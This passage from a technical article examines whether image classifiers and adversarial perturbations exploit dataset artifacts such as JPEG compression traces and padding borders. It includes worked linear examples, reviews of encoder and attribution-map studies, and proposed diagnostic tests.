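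Maguolo and Nanni scored each pair of datasets by the area under the ROC curve (AUC), which is the probability that the network ranks a random image from one dataset above a random image from the other. Guessing gives 0.5. The six pairs scored between 0.928 and 0.999. For comparison, they cite an AUC of 0.76 for a network that detected pneumonia in complete X-rays from one of these datasets. They suspected that AlexNet was using the images' proportions or contrast, so they cropped the X-rays to nearly square, evened out the contrast, and repeated the test with a black square of 240 pixels. The scores were still between 0.921 and 0.997.

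Maguolo and Nanni next trained the network to separate COVID-19 images from all others, again with the centres blacked out, but this time they took the other test images from a dataset left out of training. The AUC fell to 0.68 for one dataset and 0.62 for another. For the third, a collection of children's X-rays, it was 0.36 or 0.42, depending on how they split the COVID-19 images. The network labelled nearly everything as COVID-19, apparently because it had learned to recognise the non-COVID sources in its training data and put images from any other source in the remaining category.

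The area around the black square contains more than padding, however. In an X-ray it can include shoulders and ribs, which are smaller in a child than in an adult, and in a photograph of an aeroplane it is often sky. A high score from the border-only classifier therefore shows that the edges of the images predict the label, but not necessarily that the padding does. To test the padding itself, researchers can train the classifier only on the padded strips, or only on the measured width and colour of the border. If the score stays high when they replace the padding in every image with the same flat grey, the classifier must be using something other than the padding's original pixel values, such as the width of the strips or the scene beside them.

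The border-only baseline does not need file headers, so researchers could run it on CIFAR-10. The outermost ring of a CIFAR-10 image contains 124 of its 1,024 pixels.

### Testing whether a network registers compression

If the audit finds a cue, the next step is to test whether the model detects it. In *Processing and acquisition traces in visual encoders*, Ramos, Stojnić and colleagues (2025) tested 47 visual encoders, which are networks that turn an image into a list of numbers, called an embedding, for uses such as classification or image search. They recompressed each training photograph at one of six settings (quality 75, 85 or 95, each with 4:2:0 or 4:4:4 chroma subsampling). They then trained a linear classifier to predict the setting from the embedding, keeping the encoder fixed.

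They chose the setting for each photograph at random, so the classifier could not infer it from what the photograph shows. Guessing would be right 16.7% of the time. On ImageNet, the classifier was right more than 80% of the time with some encoders trained to match images to captions, as CLIP is. It generally did worst with encoders trained without labels or captions.

Each encoder resized and cropped the photographs as usual before computing the embedding, so compression traces can survive an ordinary input pipeline well enough for a network to detect them. The encoders vary widely in sensitivity, though, and the most sensitive ones are not the kind of model used in the perturbation experiments. Stojnić and colleagues report 37.3% accuracy on the same six settings for a ResNet-50 trained on the ordinary ImageNet, well above chance but far below 80%.

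In a border-only variant of the test, Ramos and colleagues blacked out the central 95% of each photograph, which leaves a frame about three pixels wide on an image of 224 by 224 pixels. Encoders could no longer recognise what the photographs showed. But a linear classifier still identified the camera manufacturer, out of nine, more than 20% of the time with every caption-trained encoder, and more than 30% with some. Guessing would give 11%. So even a thin strip of real image can carry information about how someone took the picture. Accuracy rose when they left more of the image visible, perhaps because people use different cameras for different subjects.

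A network can encode the compression setting without using it to classify. Stojnić and colleagues measured how accurately metadata labels could be predicted from each of the five blocks of layers in a ResNet-50. In a network trained on the ordinary ImageNet, accuracy rose up to the third block and then fell, so the later layers discarded some of the information the earlier ones had encoded. Finding such information in a middle layer is therefore weak evidence that it affects the output.

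Ramos and colleagues measured influence by changing the compression of the training photographs and checking whether the predicted class changed. They used a nearest-neighbour classifier, which compares the embedding of a test photograph with those of the training photographs and predicts the class from the ten closest. Suppose the test photograph shows a dog and has quality 75. In the favourable arrangement, all the training photographs of dogs also have quality 75 and all the others have quality 95. The unfavourable arrangement swaps the two qualities in the training photographs. If only the content mattered, accuracy would be the same in both arrangements.

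Accuracy changed for many encoders. JPEG compression shifted it more than sharpening or resizing did, and caption-trained encoders were again the most sensitive. Ramos and colleagues also ran a more familiar robustness test, in which all the training photographs had one setting and the test photograph had another. Accuracy then usually fell only slightly below its level when all the settings matched, probably because a mismatch shared by every training photograph gives no class an advantage. A model can therefore pass an ordinary JPEG robustness test and still be misled when compression varies with class.

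For the ResNet-50 trained on ordinary ImageNet, the gap between the favourable and unfavourable arrangements was 2.7 percentage points, and accuracy on unaltered images was 78.2%. This is a small effect, given that the arrangements tie compression to class completely, whereas the two are nearly independent in ImageNet. The test measures the embedding and not the network's final layer, which could give the trace more or less weight. An attack works on the output of that layer, so researchers who study perturbations should repeat the comparison on the output of their source model.

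Ramos and colleagues found a similar effect for cameras. They took 730 pairs of photographs, each showing the same scene through a smartphone and an older digital camera, and tested whether encoders could find a given photograph's partner in a collection. One encoder succeeded almost every time when the wrong answers came from the other type of camera, but less than 85% of the time when they came from the same type as the query. Because both photographs in a pair show the same scene, differences in what people choose to photograph with each type of camera cannot explain the drop.

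### Training networks on JPEG settings tied to classes

These tests show that networks respond to compression but not why. Stojnić and colleagues propose that networks learn this response because compression predicts the label in their training data. They first compared published models trained on the 1,000-class ImageNet with models of the same four architectures trained on ImageNet21k, where compression and label are more strongly associated. The ImageNet21k models registered compression more strongly and were more easily misled by it. But ImageNet21k also has many more images and classes, and the training procedures differed slightly, so the comparison cannot show that the stronger association caused these differences.

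They then controlled the association themselves. They defined 22 JPEG settings by combining 11 quality levels between 75 and 95 with two kinds of chroma subsampling, and assigned one at random to each of the 1,000 ImageNet classes. They recompressed every training image, using its class's setting with probability p and a random setting otherwise. Compression and class are therefore independent at p = 0, and every image in a class has the same setting at p = 1. V roughly equals p in this design, so the value of 0.047 measured in ordinary ImageNet corresponds to compressing about 5% of the images with their class's setting, or about 4% after the correction for chance.

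Stojnić and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 from scratch on each of seven versions with different values of p, then tested each network on the original test images and on test images recompressed by the same rule as the training images. Accuracy on the original images did not noticeably drop while the association was weak, but fell increasingly as the association became strong. Accuracy on the recompressed images rose with the strength of the association. The gap between the two grew because the networks relied increasingly on compression, which helped only on the recompressed images.

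At p = 1, the JPEG setting rules out about 955 classes, so a network only has to tell the remaining 45 or so apart. This possible gain is easy to underestimate because guessing the class from the setting alone would be right only about 2.2% of the time. V is 1 here because each class has only one setting, even though around 45 classes share that setting.

Stojnić and colleagues saved each image from two classes at two JPEG settings and plotted the embeddings. In the network trained at p = 1, where class and compression were most strongly associated, the images grouped by JPEG setting and the two classes were almost completely mixed. In the network trained on ordinary ImageNet, the classes were reasonably well separated and the settings overlapped. Sensitivity to the processing setting also grew with the association in two vision transformers, which have a different architecture from ResNet-50,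 and in a ResNet-50 trained with class tied to resizing instead of compression.

Networks trained with a strong association between class and JPEG setting also revealed more about resizing, camera manufacturer and aperture, although none of these had been tied to class. An audit that checks a model for sensitivity to one kind of trace may therefore detect sensitivity that the model acquired from another kind.

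In a variant, Stojnić and colleagues tied all the images in some classes to a setting and left the other classes random. Tying 20% of the classes, for example, had a stronger effect than tying 20% of the images in every class. They suggest that it matters more when whole classes are affected. However, V is also higher when 20% of the classes are tied, at about √0.2, or 0.45, compared with 0.2 when 20% of the images in every class are tied. The stronger association could explain at least part of the stronger effect.

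This is good evidence that a network will learn to use compression when compression strongly predicts the label, but weaker evidence about ordinary ImageNet. The network trained at p = 0 revealed less about JPEG settings than the one trained on the original files, and Stojnić and colleagues take this to confirm that the original files contain an association that networks learn. But besides breaking any link between compression and class, random recompression shows the network every class at many different settings, which could teach it to ignore compression even if the original files contained no such link.

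A model that responds to compression has not necessarily learned a compression cue from its dataset. Stojnić and colleagues also trained a model on pictures from the image generator Stable Diffusion, all saved at the same high-quality JPEG setting so that the setting could not predict the class. The model still identified the six test settings with 29.9% accuracy, and the gap between the favourable and unfavourable arrangements was 2.0 points. Both figures are only somewhat lower than those for the ordinary ImageNet. They suggest that the generator reproduced traces from its own training photographs. Another possible explanation is that any network that uses fine detail responds when compression changes that detail.

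Camera settings can be much more strongly associated with image content than JPEG settings are in ImageNet. Stojnić and colleagues sorted the captions of about 40 million web images into 6,238 topics and compared the topics with the recorded manufacturer, aperture, exposure and light sensitivity. V was 0.255 in a random sample of 6.4 million images, and 0.396 and 0.166 in two other sets of the same size that they selected. A ResNet-50 trained on the set with the strongest association recognised content least well and was most easily misled by the type of camera. Aperture and exposure also change how a scene looks, such as by blurring the background, so not all of this association comes from artifact cues.

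### What attribution maps can find

Attribution maps, which colour each pixel by how much it appears to have contributed to a classifier's output, are a popular way to look for unwanted cues. *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* used them to find the aeroplane borders in PASCAL VOC. An earlier look through the maps for all 20 classes had missed the pattern. It was found only after a program shrank the maps, linked each one to those most similar to it, and sorted the linked maps into groups, one of which held the aeroplane maps with highlighted borders.

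The replacement tests that followed are stronger evidence than the maps. On aeroplane photographs, sky-blue strips lowered the "aeroplane" score much less than strips of a random colour did. The network therefore responded to the border's colour as well as its smoothness.

Anders, Weber and colleagues (2020) extended the grouping method to ImageNet in *Finding and Removing Clever Hans*. They found a group of "mountain bike" photographs with a distinctive grey border and a watermark, and a few round-cornered photographs of stoles (a kind of shawl). They also scored each class by how clearly its maps fell into separate groups, then inspected the 20 highest-scoring classes, the 20 lowest-scoring and 63 random ones. A high score was a good sign of an artifact, but some of the lowest-scoring classes contained artifacts too. In a test with coloured digits, the method missed an artifact that clearly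 affected the network's answers.

A border that shows up in the maps may also have little effect. Anders and colleagues pasted artifacts into every validation image and measured their network's accuracy. Rounded corners made little difference, but the pattern of cut lines from the "jigsaw puzzle" class made accuracy collapse. The same search had found both artifacts, but only the pasting test revealed this difference in their effects.

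Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026), in *Feature salience*, raise the more basic objection that attribution maps may mostly reflect what stands out in the test image. They trained networks to tell cats from dogs on three versions of the same photographs. In one, a translucent watermark appeared on 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats. In another, it appeared on half of each, so it carried no information about the class. The third had no watermarks. They then applied five attribution methods to the same test photographs with and without the watermark.

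With all three kinds of network, the watermarked area received about twice the average weight when the watermark was present and about the average when it was absent. If the maps showed what a network had learned, the watermark should have received much more weight in the version where it predicted the class. The presence of a watermark in the test image explained between 45% and 67% of the variation in this weight, depending on the method, but whether the watermark had predicted the class or been uninformative in training explained only 2% or 3%. The watermark received the most weight in networks trained without watermarks. The maps also looked much like the output of a simple edge detector, which involves no trained network.

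The networks themselves had learned very different things. Clark and colleagues measured this by testing each network on all three versions, scored by AUC:

| Training images | Test: watermark mostly on dogs | Test: watermark on half of each | Test: no watermark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Watermark mostly on dogs | 0.923 | 0.790 | 0.863 |
| Watermark on half of each | 0.887 | 0.886 | 0.892 |
| No watermark | 0.847 | 0.871 | 0.898 |

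The network that could use the watermark lost 13 points when the watermark stopped predicting the class. The network that had seen the watermark equally often on cats and dogs lost almost nothing on any version of the test images. Changing the test images therefore revealed a dependence on the watermark that was barely visible in the maps.

Clark and colleagues used one type of network, the default settings of each method, and a conspicuous watermark, so other combinations may give better results. They also found small but consistent differences in the expected direction, so the maps do depend to some extent on what the network learned. The objection still applies to padding, where the border between a photograph and a black bar is often the sharpest edge in the picture. A bright line at that border in a map is a reason to replace the bar and check whether the output changes.

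Attribution maps are even less useful for compression. They show which parts of an image influenced a network's output, so they can point to a strip of padding, which has its own location. Compression leaves traces in every block of the image, including those that contain the dog. If a network relied on the rounding of the coefficients in the dog's fur, the map would highlight the dog, just as it would for a network that had learned what fur looks like.

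## How an attack writes a dataset cue into a perturbation

When a cue predicts the label and the source model responds to it, an attack can flip the output by changing the cue while leaving the depicted object almost unchanged. Whether it does so depends mainly on how much the features vary, because the attack can change pixels only by a limited amount, and that change has more effect on features that vary little. A model with two features is enough to show this.

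### A worked example with two features

The numbers in this example are invented. There are two equally common classes, y = +1 and y = −1, and each image consists of two numbers, "shape" and "cue", in the same units. Shape averages +1 in one class and −1 in the other, while cue averages +0.1 and −0.1 respectively. Within each class, the two vary independently, with a standard deviation of 1 for shape and 0.1 for cue.

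Each of the two features alone predicts the right class 84.1% of the time, because its average in each class lies one standard deviation from the dividing line at zero. A classifier that combines them is right 92.1% of the time.

Ilyas and colleagues analyse the same kind of problem, in which the points in each class are normally distributed. The best classifier takes the sign of a weighted sum with weights Σ⁻¹μ, where μ contains the feature averages and Σ contains the variances and covariances within a class. For independent features, each weight is the average divided by the variance, so shape gets 1/1² = 1 and the cue gets 0.1/0.1² = 10. A least-squares fit to the labels gives 1/3 and 10/3, which have the same ratio and so define the same classifier. The cue's weight is larger only because its values are smaller, and the two features contribute equally to a typical score.

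For a linear classifier, the gradient of the score is simply the list of weights. An L2 attack therefore moves every image along the direction (1, 10). The squares of these numbers are 1 and 100, so 100/101, or 99%, of the perturbation's squared size falls on the cue. With an attack size of 0.3, the perturbation towards y = +1 is

$$\delta=\frac{0.3}{\sqrt{101}}\,(1,\,10)\approx(0.030,\;0.299)$$

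An average image from class −1 has a shape value of −1 and a cue value of −0.1. The attack barely changes the shape value, to −0.97, but flips the sign of the cue value, to about +0.20, which is twice the average for the other class.

A formula from Goh restates this contrast in terms of robust and non-robust features. For a linear feature scaled to variance 1, the correlation with the label under an L2 attack of size ε is the ordinary correlation minus ε divided by the feature's original standard deviation over the whole dataset. That standard deviation includes the difference between the classes, so it is √2 for shape and 0.1√2 for the cue. Both features have an ordinary correlation of 0.71, but under an attack of size ε = 0.3 the correlation is 0.49 for shape and −1.41 for the cue. By the definitions of Ilyas and colleagues, shape is robust here and the cue is useful but non-robust.

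### What the student learns

Now give every image a random target t, move it by 0.3 towards t, and train a linear student on the results. Each target label receives images from both original classes, so the variance within a label is larger than it was within a class. It is 2 for shape and 0.02 for the cue. The two features also have a covariance of 0.1, because both depend on the original class. The only difference between the two target labels is the perturbation, so the student's weights are

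$$\begin{pmatrix}2 & 0.1\\ 0.1 & 0.02\end{pmatrix}^{-1}\begin{pmatrix}0.030\\ 0.299\end{pmatrix}\approx\begin{pmatrix}-0.98\\ 19.8\end{pmatrix}$$

Least squares gives these weights divided by about 6.9, which again makes no difference to the predictions.

The weight on shape is negative even though the attack moved shape slightly towards the target. Part of each image's cue comes from its original class, which is unrelated to the random target. Shape carries information about the original class, so subtracting some of it cancels part of this unwanted variation.

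On an original test image, the student's score averages −0.98 + 1.98 = 1.00 in the correct direction, with a standard deviation of √(0.98² + 1.98²) = 2.21. This average is 0.455 standard deviations above zero, so the student classifies 67.6% of these images correctly, even though its training labels were random with respect to what the training images showed.

A researcher could make the cue independent of the label by shuffling the cue values among the test images. Half the images would then have a cue that fits their class, and the student would still classify 67.6% of those correctly. The other half would have a cue from the opposite class, and the student would classify only 9.0% of those correctly, for an average accuracy of 38.3%. Setting the cue to zero in every image would leave only shape, which the student associates with the wrong class, and accuracy would fall to 15.9%.

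With two classes, the shifted-target set gives every image the opposite label. The same calculation produces nearly the same student:

| Classifier | Original test data | Cue shuffled | Cue set to zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source model | 92.1% | 71.1% | 84.1% |
| Student, random targets | 67.6% | 38.3% | 15.9% |
| Student, shifted targets | 67.7% | 38.4% | 15.9% |

In this example the shifted-target set gives no protection against the cue, but that depends on the size of the attack. An attack of size 0.1 would cancel the cue without reversing it. The student trained on shifted targets would then learn little except to associate shape with the wrong label, and would score about 16% on the original test data. Given unlimited training data, the random-target student would still score 67.6%, because a smaller perturbation points in the same direction.

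The example also adds to Goh's measurement of leakage. A random-target student that saw only shape would learn a positive weight for it from the shift of 0.03 and, with enough data, would reach 84.1%. A student that also sees the cue gives shape a negative weight. So a test that restricts the student to robust features can show that those features carry information about the target, but not that an unrestricted student uses them in the same way.

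The student can rely on the cue even when the attack doesn't put most of the perturbation there. An L-infinity attack changes both features by the same amount, so each receives half of the squared size. The random-target student's weights are then in the ratio −1 to 23.75, and it scores 70.3% on the original data. The cue is easy to learn because an equal shift is ten times larger relative to the cue's usual variation than to the other feature's.

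### How far the example carries over to networks

Wang, Pan and Wang (2026) published the closest calculation in *On the Effects of Adversarial Perturbations on Distribution Robustness*. They fitted a linear classifier to simulated data in which one feature always matched the label and another usually did. They perturbed the data using that classifier's gradient, fitted a second classifier to the result, and tested it on data where the unreliable feature no longer predicted the label. When the unreliable feature was easier to separate and strongly correlated with the label, the perturbations could make the second classifier less accurate. With a weaker correlation, L-infinity perturbations could make it more accurate.

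This confirms that perturbations can change how much a second classifier relies on an unreliable feature. But the experiments kept the true labels, and the attack pushed each point away from its own label, so a student could not learn a reversed cue in the way described above. The theoretical comparison also gave both features the same variance, which removes the difference in scale that the two-feature example depends on.

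Adversarial training changes the weights in the way one would expect. In the Gaussian model of Ilyas and colleagues, it replaces each variance σ² with

$$\sigma_r^2=\tfrac12\sigma^2+\tfrac1\lambda+\sqrt{\tfrac{\sigma^2}{\lambda}+\tfrac{\sigma^4}{4}}$$

where λ falls as the training attack gets stronger. Setting λ to 10, purely for illustration, raises the variance of shape from 1 to 1.19 and that of the cue from 0.01 to 0.137. The weights become 0.84 and 0.73, and the cue's share of an L2 perturbation drops from 99% to 43%. The low scores of students taught by an adversarially trained source model would follow from this whether the faint features were artifact cues or fine details of the objects.

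Real images rarely contain a single direction that, like the cue, is highly useful but not robust. When Goh plotted the main directions of variation in CIFAR-10 trucks and frogs, those with the finest detail were less robust and less useful, and none combined high usefulness with low robustness. Goh had to construct such features, either by mixing robust and non-robust features, as described earlier, or by adding many weak, non-robust ones together. A compression trace could plausibly resemble a sum of many weak features, because it repeats in every block, and an image of 224 by 224 pixels has room for 784 blocks.

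However, the trace is not a linear feature, so no fixed weighted sum of pixels can detect it. At quality 75, the coefficient discussed earlier may be 30 in one block and −30 in another, and both values are consistent with the same quantization table. A network can detect the trace, but the pixel change that strengthens it will differ from image to image.

A source model may also have weaknesses that don't correspond to anything in the data. Nakkiran constructed a task of classifying all-black and all-white images, with random pixel noise added and 10% of the labels wrong. On a scale where black is −1 and white is +1, a linear classifier could separate the two classes perfectly even if an attack changed every pixel by 0.9. But when a ResNet-18 was trained on 10,000 examples until it also fitted the wrong labels, changes of 0.01 flipped its predictions on almost every test image. So a perturbation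 that works may carry an artifact cue, a visual feature, a quirk of that network, or a mixture of these. The student's success on clean images makes a pure quirk unlikely, but it doesn't show whether the perturbation carries an artifact cue or a visual feature.

### Faint traces and visible borders

The two-feature calculation doesn't depend on which feature belongs to the object, so the weights are the same if the large feature is a wide border and the small one is a fine pattern in an animal's fur. The attack now puts 99% of its squared size on the fur, and the student learns a genuine visual feature. It again scores 67.6% on the original test data, but shuffling the borders raises its accuracy to 79.3%, because the border had been pulling it towards the wrong answer. In this example, breaking the link between an artifact cue and the label lowers the student's accuracy if the cue is faint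 and raises it if the cue is large.

Suppose one class has black bars 28 pixels deep at the top and bottom of a 224-pixel image. Turning those bars mid-grey means changing 37,632 colour values by about 0.5 each, an L2 distance of 97. The experiments limited perturbations on Restricted ImageNet to an L2 distance of 3, so an attack could cover about 3% of the distance, which is enough to add a faint trace of a border but not to add or remove a whole one.

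Moving one luminance coefficient in every block by half a quantisation step at quality 75 requires an even change of 3/8 of a grey level. That is an L2 distance of only 0.57 for a 224 by 224 image, and 0.08 for a CIFAR-10 image, where the limit is 0.5. An attack can therefore alter several coefficients in every block and stay within the limit. Full recompression at quality 75 may change a detailed photograph by more than the limit allows, so an attack may not be able to copy the whole trace, but copying part of it may be enough if the source model responds to that part.

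With random targets, a slight shift towards the target's usual border can leak into the labels, just as the robust features did in Goh's test. The shifted-target set controls for wide borders, so its accuracies of 43.7% and 64.4% are good evidence against an explanation based on them. These accuracies are no evidence against an explanation based on compression, because the set doesn't control for compression traces that the attack can reverse.

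Some padding cues are faint enough to fall on the compression side of this divide. If the margins in one class are pure white and those in another are five grey levels darker, a person will hardly notice the difference, and an L2 attack on a CIFAR-10 image can change the outermost ring by more than that. JPEG noise in a margin is fainter still. To find out which side a cue falls on, researchers can measure the L2 distance between an image with the cue and the same image without it, then compare that distance with the attack's limit. This is only a rough check, because a network may respond to a small part of a large cue.

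### Tests on the perturbation itself

Researchers can also examine the perturbations directly. No published study appears to have run the four tests below on the random-target or shifted-target sets, so the predictions are based on the mechanism rather than on observed results.

All four work best as comparisons between target classes. The experimenter perturbs an image towards a class whose training photographs mostly have a certain compression or border, then perturbs the same original image towards a class whose photographs mostly lack it. Anything all perturbations share, such as a bias towards fine detail, largely cancels out in the comparison.

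| Test | Prediction if the perturbation carries an artifact cue | Prediction if it carries only visual features |
|---|---|---|
| Share of squared size in the border | Larger for targets with a distinctive border | Follows where the target's objects and backgrounds appear |
| Spectrum on the 8 by 8 grid | Changes when the measuring grid moves off the compression grid | The same wherever the grid starts |
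| Overlap with the difference between two JPEG settings | Points towards the target's usual setting | No consistent link to the target's usual setting |
| Output of a JPEG-quality predictor | Moves towards the target's usual setting | Moves by a similar amount for every target |

The border's share of a perturbation's energy is the sum of squared changes in the border divided by the sum for the whole image. In a CIFAR-10 image, the outermost ring holds 124 of the 1,024 pixels, so an even perturbation puts 12.1% of its energy there. A padding cue should raise the share above 12.1%, mainly for the target classes that have the cue.

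The test isn't very informative for L-infinity attacks, because most pixels end up near the perturbation limit wherever they are. Researchers could compare the size of the gradient in the two regions instead. A high share could also come from sky or grass, which often reach the edge of a photograph, or from edge effects caused by zero padding inside the network.

Changing the border and checking whether the prediction changes can mislead, because such changes also occur in ordinary images. *Natural Jammers* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared a standard ResNet-50 with an adversarially trained one on the 50,000 ImageNet validation photographs and found 2,140 that only the adversarially trained network classified correctly. After 2% was cropped from the edges, about a third of these images no longer met this condition. Painting over the border also restored some correct predictions.

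Yet the group stayed about the same size, because the crop caused the standard network to misclassify images it had previously got right. Zhang and colleagues conclude that slight changes to the images alter which ones the network misclassifies. The recovery they report is partly due to their selection of images, since the network started with every answer wrong and could only improve. A few corrected images are therefore not evidence of a padding cue. A padding test should count changes in both directions and compare classes that have the cue with classes that don't.

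A perturbation's spectrum on the compression grid is computed by dividing it into blocks of 8 by 8 pixels, applying the cosine transform to each, and averaging the squared value of each of the 64 coefficients across blocks. The calculation is then repeated with the grid moved by a few pixels. The two spectra should be much the same if the perturbation carries only detail such as fur or feathers, which does not line up with JPEG blocks, but should differ if it imitates rounding within blocks or the small jumps between them.

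This test works only where the blocks have kept their size and position. If the input pipeline shrinks a photograph from 384 to 256 pixels on its shorter side, the blocks shrink from 8 pixels to about 5.3, and photographs of different sizes end up with different grids. The network's architecture can also leave repeating patterns in the gradient. A ResNet-50 halves the resolution of its input five times, so these patterns can repeat every 2, 4, 8, 16 or 32 pixels even if no image was ever a JPEG. To tell them apart from compression patterns, researchers can shift the whole image by three pixels before the attack. Only the patterns due to compression will move with the image.

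Without a grid, the overall spectrum is weaker evidence. Perturbations can contain a lot of fine detail for many reasons, and the effect of that detail depends on the image around it. Zhang and colleagues took the high frequencies from images that the standard network had misclassified and combined them with the low frequencies of images that both networks had classified correctly. The hybrids received the misclassified image's wrong label in only 0.17% of cases. When they reassembled a misclassified image from its own frequencies, the wrong label returned in 99.9% of cases. The experiment used natural patterns rather than attacks, but it suggests that a list of frequencies is not enough to infer how a network will respond.

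**Overlap with a change of JPEG setting.** Save the same image x at two settings, subtract one result from the other, and measure how closely the perturbation δ points in the same direction:

$$\text{overlap}=\frac{\delta\cdot\left(J_{75}(x)-J_{95}(x)\right)}{\lVert\delta\rVert\,\lVert J_{75}(x)-J_{95}(x)\rVert}$$

J₇₅ and J₉₅ stand for compression at qualities 75 and 95. The overlap is 1 for identical directions, −1 for opposite ones and near 0 for unrelated ones. Two random directions in a 224 by 224 pixel image typically overlap by about 0.003, so even a small value can be well above chance.

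It is better to compute the overlap between the perturbation and the difference for each image separately, then average the overlaps. Averaging the difference over many images first and comparing every perturbation with that one template would probably miss the trace, because rounding errors cancel. With a step of 6, a coefficient of 32 becomes 30 and one of 34 becomes 36. The errors, −2 and +2, average to zero even though both images now carry the trace. The template would keep only effects with the same sign in most images.

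A positive overlap can also arise without any compression cue. Going from quality 95 to quality 75 removes fine detail, and so does a perturbation that smooths away fur to make a dog look like a ship. Comparing targets helps only if they differ in compression and not in how smooth their objects are. Researchers can also replace J₇₅ with a slight blur that removes a similar amount of detail. If the blur gives the same overlap, the test is detecting smoothing rather than JPEG rounding.

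One can train a predictor of JPEG quality on clean images recompressed at randomly chosen settings, then apply it to images before and after the attack. If the perturbation carries the target class's compression trace, the predicted quality should move towards the quality that is common in that class.

Almost any perturbation will move the prediction somewhat, because it disturbs the original trace. The Restricted ImageNet limit allows a typical change of about 2 grey levels per colour value. The cosine transform preserves the total squared change, so the coefficients also shift by about 2 on average, which is enough to blur clusters that lie 6 apart. A predictor may then predict high quality, whatever the target class was. Random noise of the same size is a useful baseline, but perturbations towards other classes are a better one.

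The choice of predictor also matters. The perturbation may fool a neural network predictor just as it fools other classifiers. A predictor that uses the source model's internal features may react to more than compression, since the networks Stojnić and colleagues trained on class-specific JPEG settings also became better at revealing resizing and camera make. A predictor that examines coefficient spacing is more specific, but it needs images that still have their original grid.

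Negative results on all four tests would not rule out a compression confound in the dataset, because a network may respond to an effect of compression that the tests don't measure. Positive results on the last three, with the predicted differences between targets, would be strong evidence that compression information had entered the perturbations, but they would not show how much of the student's accuracy came from it.

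### Signals built from the dataset alone

In the two-feature example, the averages and variances of the data are enough to calculate the weights (1 and 10) and the attack's direction without training a classifier. If something similar holds for photographs, a signal computed only from dataset statistics should push trained networks towards a chosen class.

Mandal, Reddy and Malatynski (2026), in *Statistical Adversaries*, tested this idea on ImageNet. They searched the dataset for patterns strongly linked to particular labels, used statistical controls to discard links that could have arisen by chance, and tested whether the remaining signals changed the predictions of trained models. They wanted to find attack directions from the source data without optimising against any model, whereas most earlier attacks use a model's responses or gradients.

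The signals changed predictions in predictable ways, were more targeted than generic corruptions, and worked across architectures. Mandal and colleagues take this as a sign that some vulnerabilities come from the dataset's structure and not from the quirks of one model. A summary on the document-sharing site DocShare describes the effects in their paper as more modest than a successful attack. The target class rose in the ranking, entered the top few predictions and produced more false positives, but did not consistently become the top prediction.

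This is the most direct support so far for the first half of the mechanism, in which label-linked statistics become sensitivities that many models share. It does not show that standard perturbations consist of these signals, and a label-linked pattern need not be an artifact. Blue sky is strongly linked to aeroplanes, but so is the outline of a wing, which is part of the object. Testing compression or padding would require building the signals from those properties alone, for example by comparing groups of images that differ in JPEG setting but not in class, and then measuring their overlap with ordinary perturbations.

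Research on backdoors faces the same ambiguity. A backdoor is a trigger pattern that makes a model give a particular answer, usually because an attacker planted it in the training data. In *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks*, Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) point out that clean datasets also contain natural triggers. Adding a tennis ball to a photograph can make an ImageNet classifier answer "tennis ball", and earlier work found that antlers push CIFAR-10 classifiers towards "deer". They argue that, without assumptions about the data, nobody can distinguish a planted trigger from an ordinary feature. Tennis balls and antlers are visual features of the classes themselves, so a pattern can have a strong and transferable effect on the output without being an artifact.

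Transfer between models has the same limitation. In *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (2022), triggers built from 100 images to work on three architectures also worked on others trained on the same dataset. The paper suggests that the models had learned similar low-level spurious features. That is plausible, but models trained on the same photographs also learn the same objects, which could explain the transfer too.

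Frequency analysis can reveal that a seemingly hidden cue is a visible texture. In *Do ImageNet-trained models learn shortcuts?*, Wang, Veldhuis and Strisciuglio (2025) looked for small sets of frequencies from which a network could recognise a class. They divided the spectrum into patches, tried many random selections of them, kept those with the lowest loss for the class, and repeated this with smaller patches. After six rounds, about 5% of the frequencies remained.

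The clearest case was "window screen". A ResNet-18 recognised 66% of the original test images of this class, but 94% when the images were reduced to the selected frequencies. The removed frequencies had apparently interfered with recognition. However, a filter that made every photograph look like a mesh could also produce a high score, because the score counts only images of window screens. Ruling this out would require the false positive rate.

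Most of the frequency shortcuts corresponded to textures, and they survived small attacks. Under one-step perturbations of four grey levels, networks were more accurate on classes with frequency shortcuts than on classes without them. Wang and colleagues attribute this to such perturbations hardly altering textures. These shortcuts therefore behave more like the wide border than like the faint cue. They are evidence that ImageNet classifiers can depend heavily on a narrow part of the spectrum, but a window screen's mesh belongs to the object, and a student cannot learn to associate the mesh with a new label from a perturbation too small to change it.

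## Cues added by the experiment's own file handling

Even when the dataset is clean, an experiment's own scripts can introduce a compression or padding cue. If a script saves, resizes or pads the perturbed images differently from the unperturbed ones, a classifier or statistical test may respond to that difference.

The risk from file handling depends on what the experiment compares. The random-target and shifted-target sets contain only perturbed images. If one script wrote them all in the same way, its traces are equally common under every label, so the student cannot use them to tell classes apart. The traces may lower the student's accuracy, because the clean test images lack them, but they cannot explain why it does well. The risk is much greater when a study compares perturbed images directly with clean ones, for example to show that perturbations contain more fine detail or to train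 a detector for them. A consistent difference in file handling then perfectly predicts which images are perturbed.

Sets that mix rewritten and untouched files fall in between. Suppose a script writes a new file only when the attack succeeds, and otherwise copies the original under the target label. If 95% of attacks towards "dog" succeed but only 70% of those towards "insect", then 5% of the "dog" files and 30% of the "insect" files are untouched. If the two classes have equally many targets, an untouched file from either class is labelled "insect" six times out of seven. The clean test images are all untouched too, so a student that learned this rule would lean towards "insect" on every one.

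### From the original file to the perturbed copy

A typical pipeline has six steps, and a difference can enter at any of them:

| Step | What may differ between the groups | What it leaves in the images |
|---|---|---|
| Decode | The image library, or whether it obeys the camera's orientation tag | Slightly different colours, or rotated pictures |
| Resize | The number of times an image passes through this step | Larger, softer objects |
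| Pad | Whether padding comes before or after colour normalisation | Borders of different colours |
| Perturb | Whether the attack covers the border, and its settings | Noise in an area that was constant |
| Round to 8 bits | Rounding, or cutting off the decimals | Slight darkening |
| Save | JPEG or PNG | A compression trace in one group only |

An experiment can easily resize the perturbed images once more than the clean ones. Many loaders scale the shorter side of a photograph to 256 pixels and cut out the central 224 by 224. Suppose the attack perturbs that crop and the script saves the result. If the same loader later reads both the original photographs and the saved crops, it enlarges each saved crop to 256 pixels and crops it again. Objects in the perturbed images then appear 14% larger than in the clean ones, and the interpolation has blurred the perturbation.

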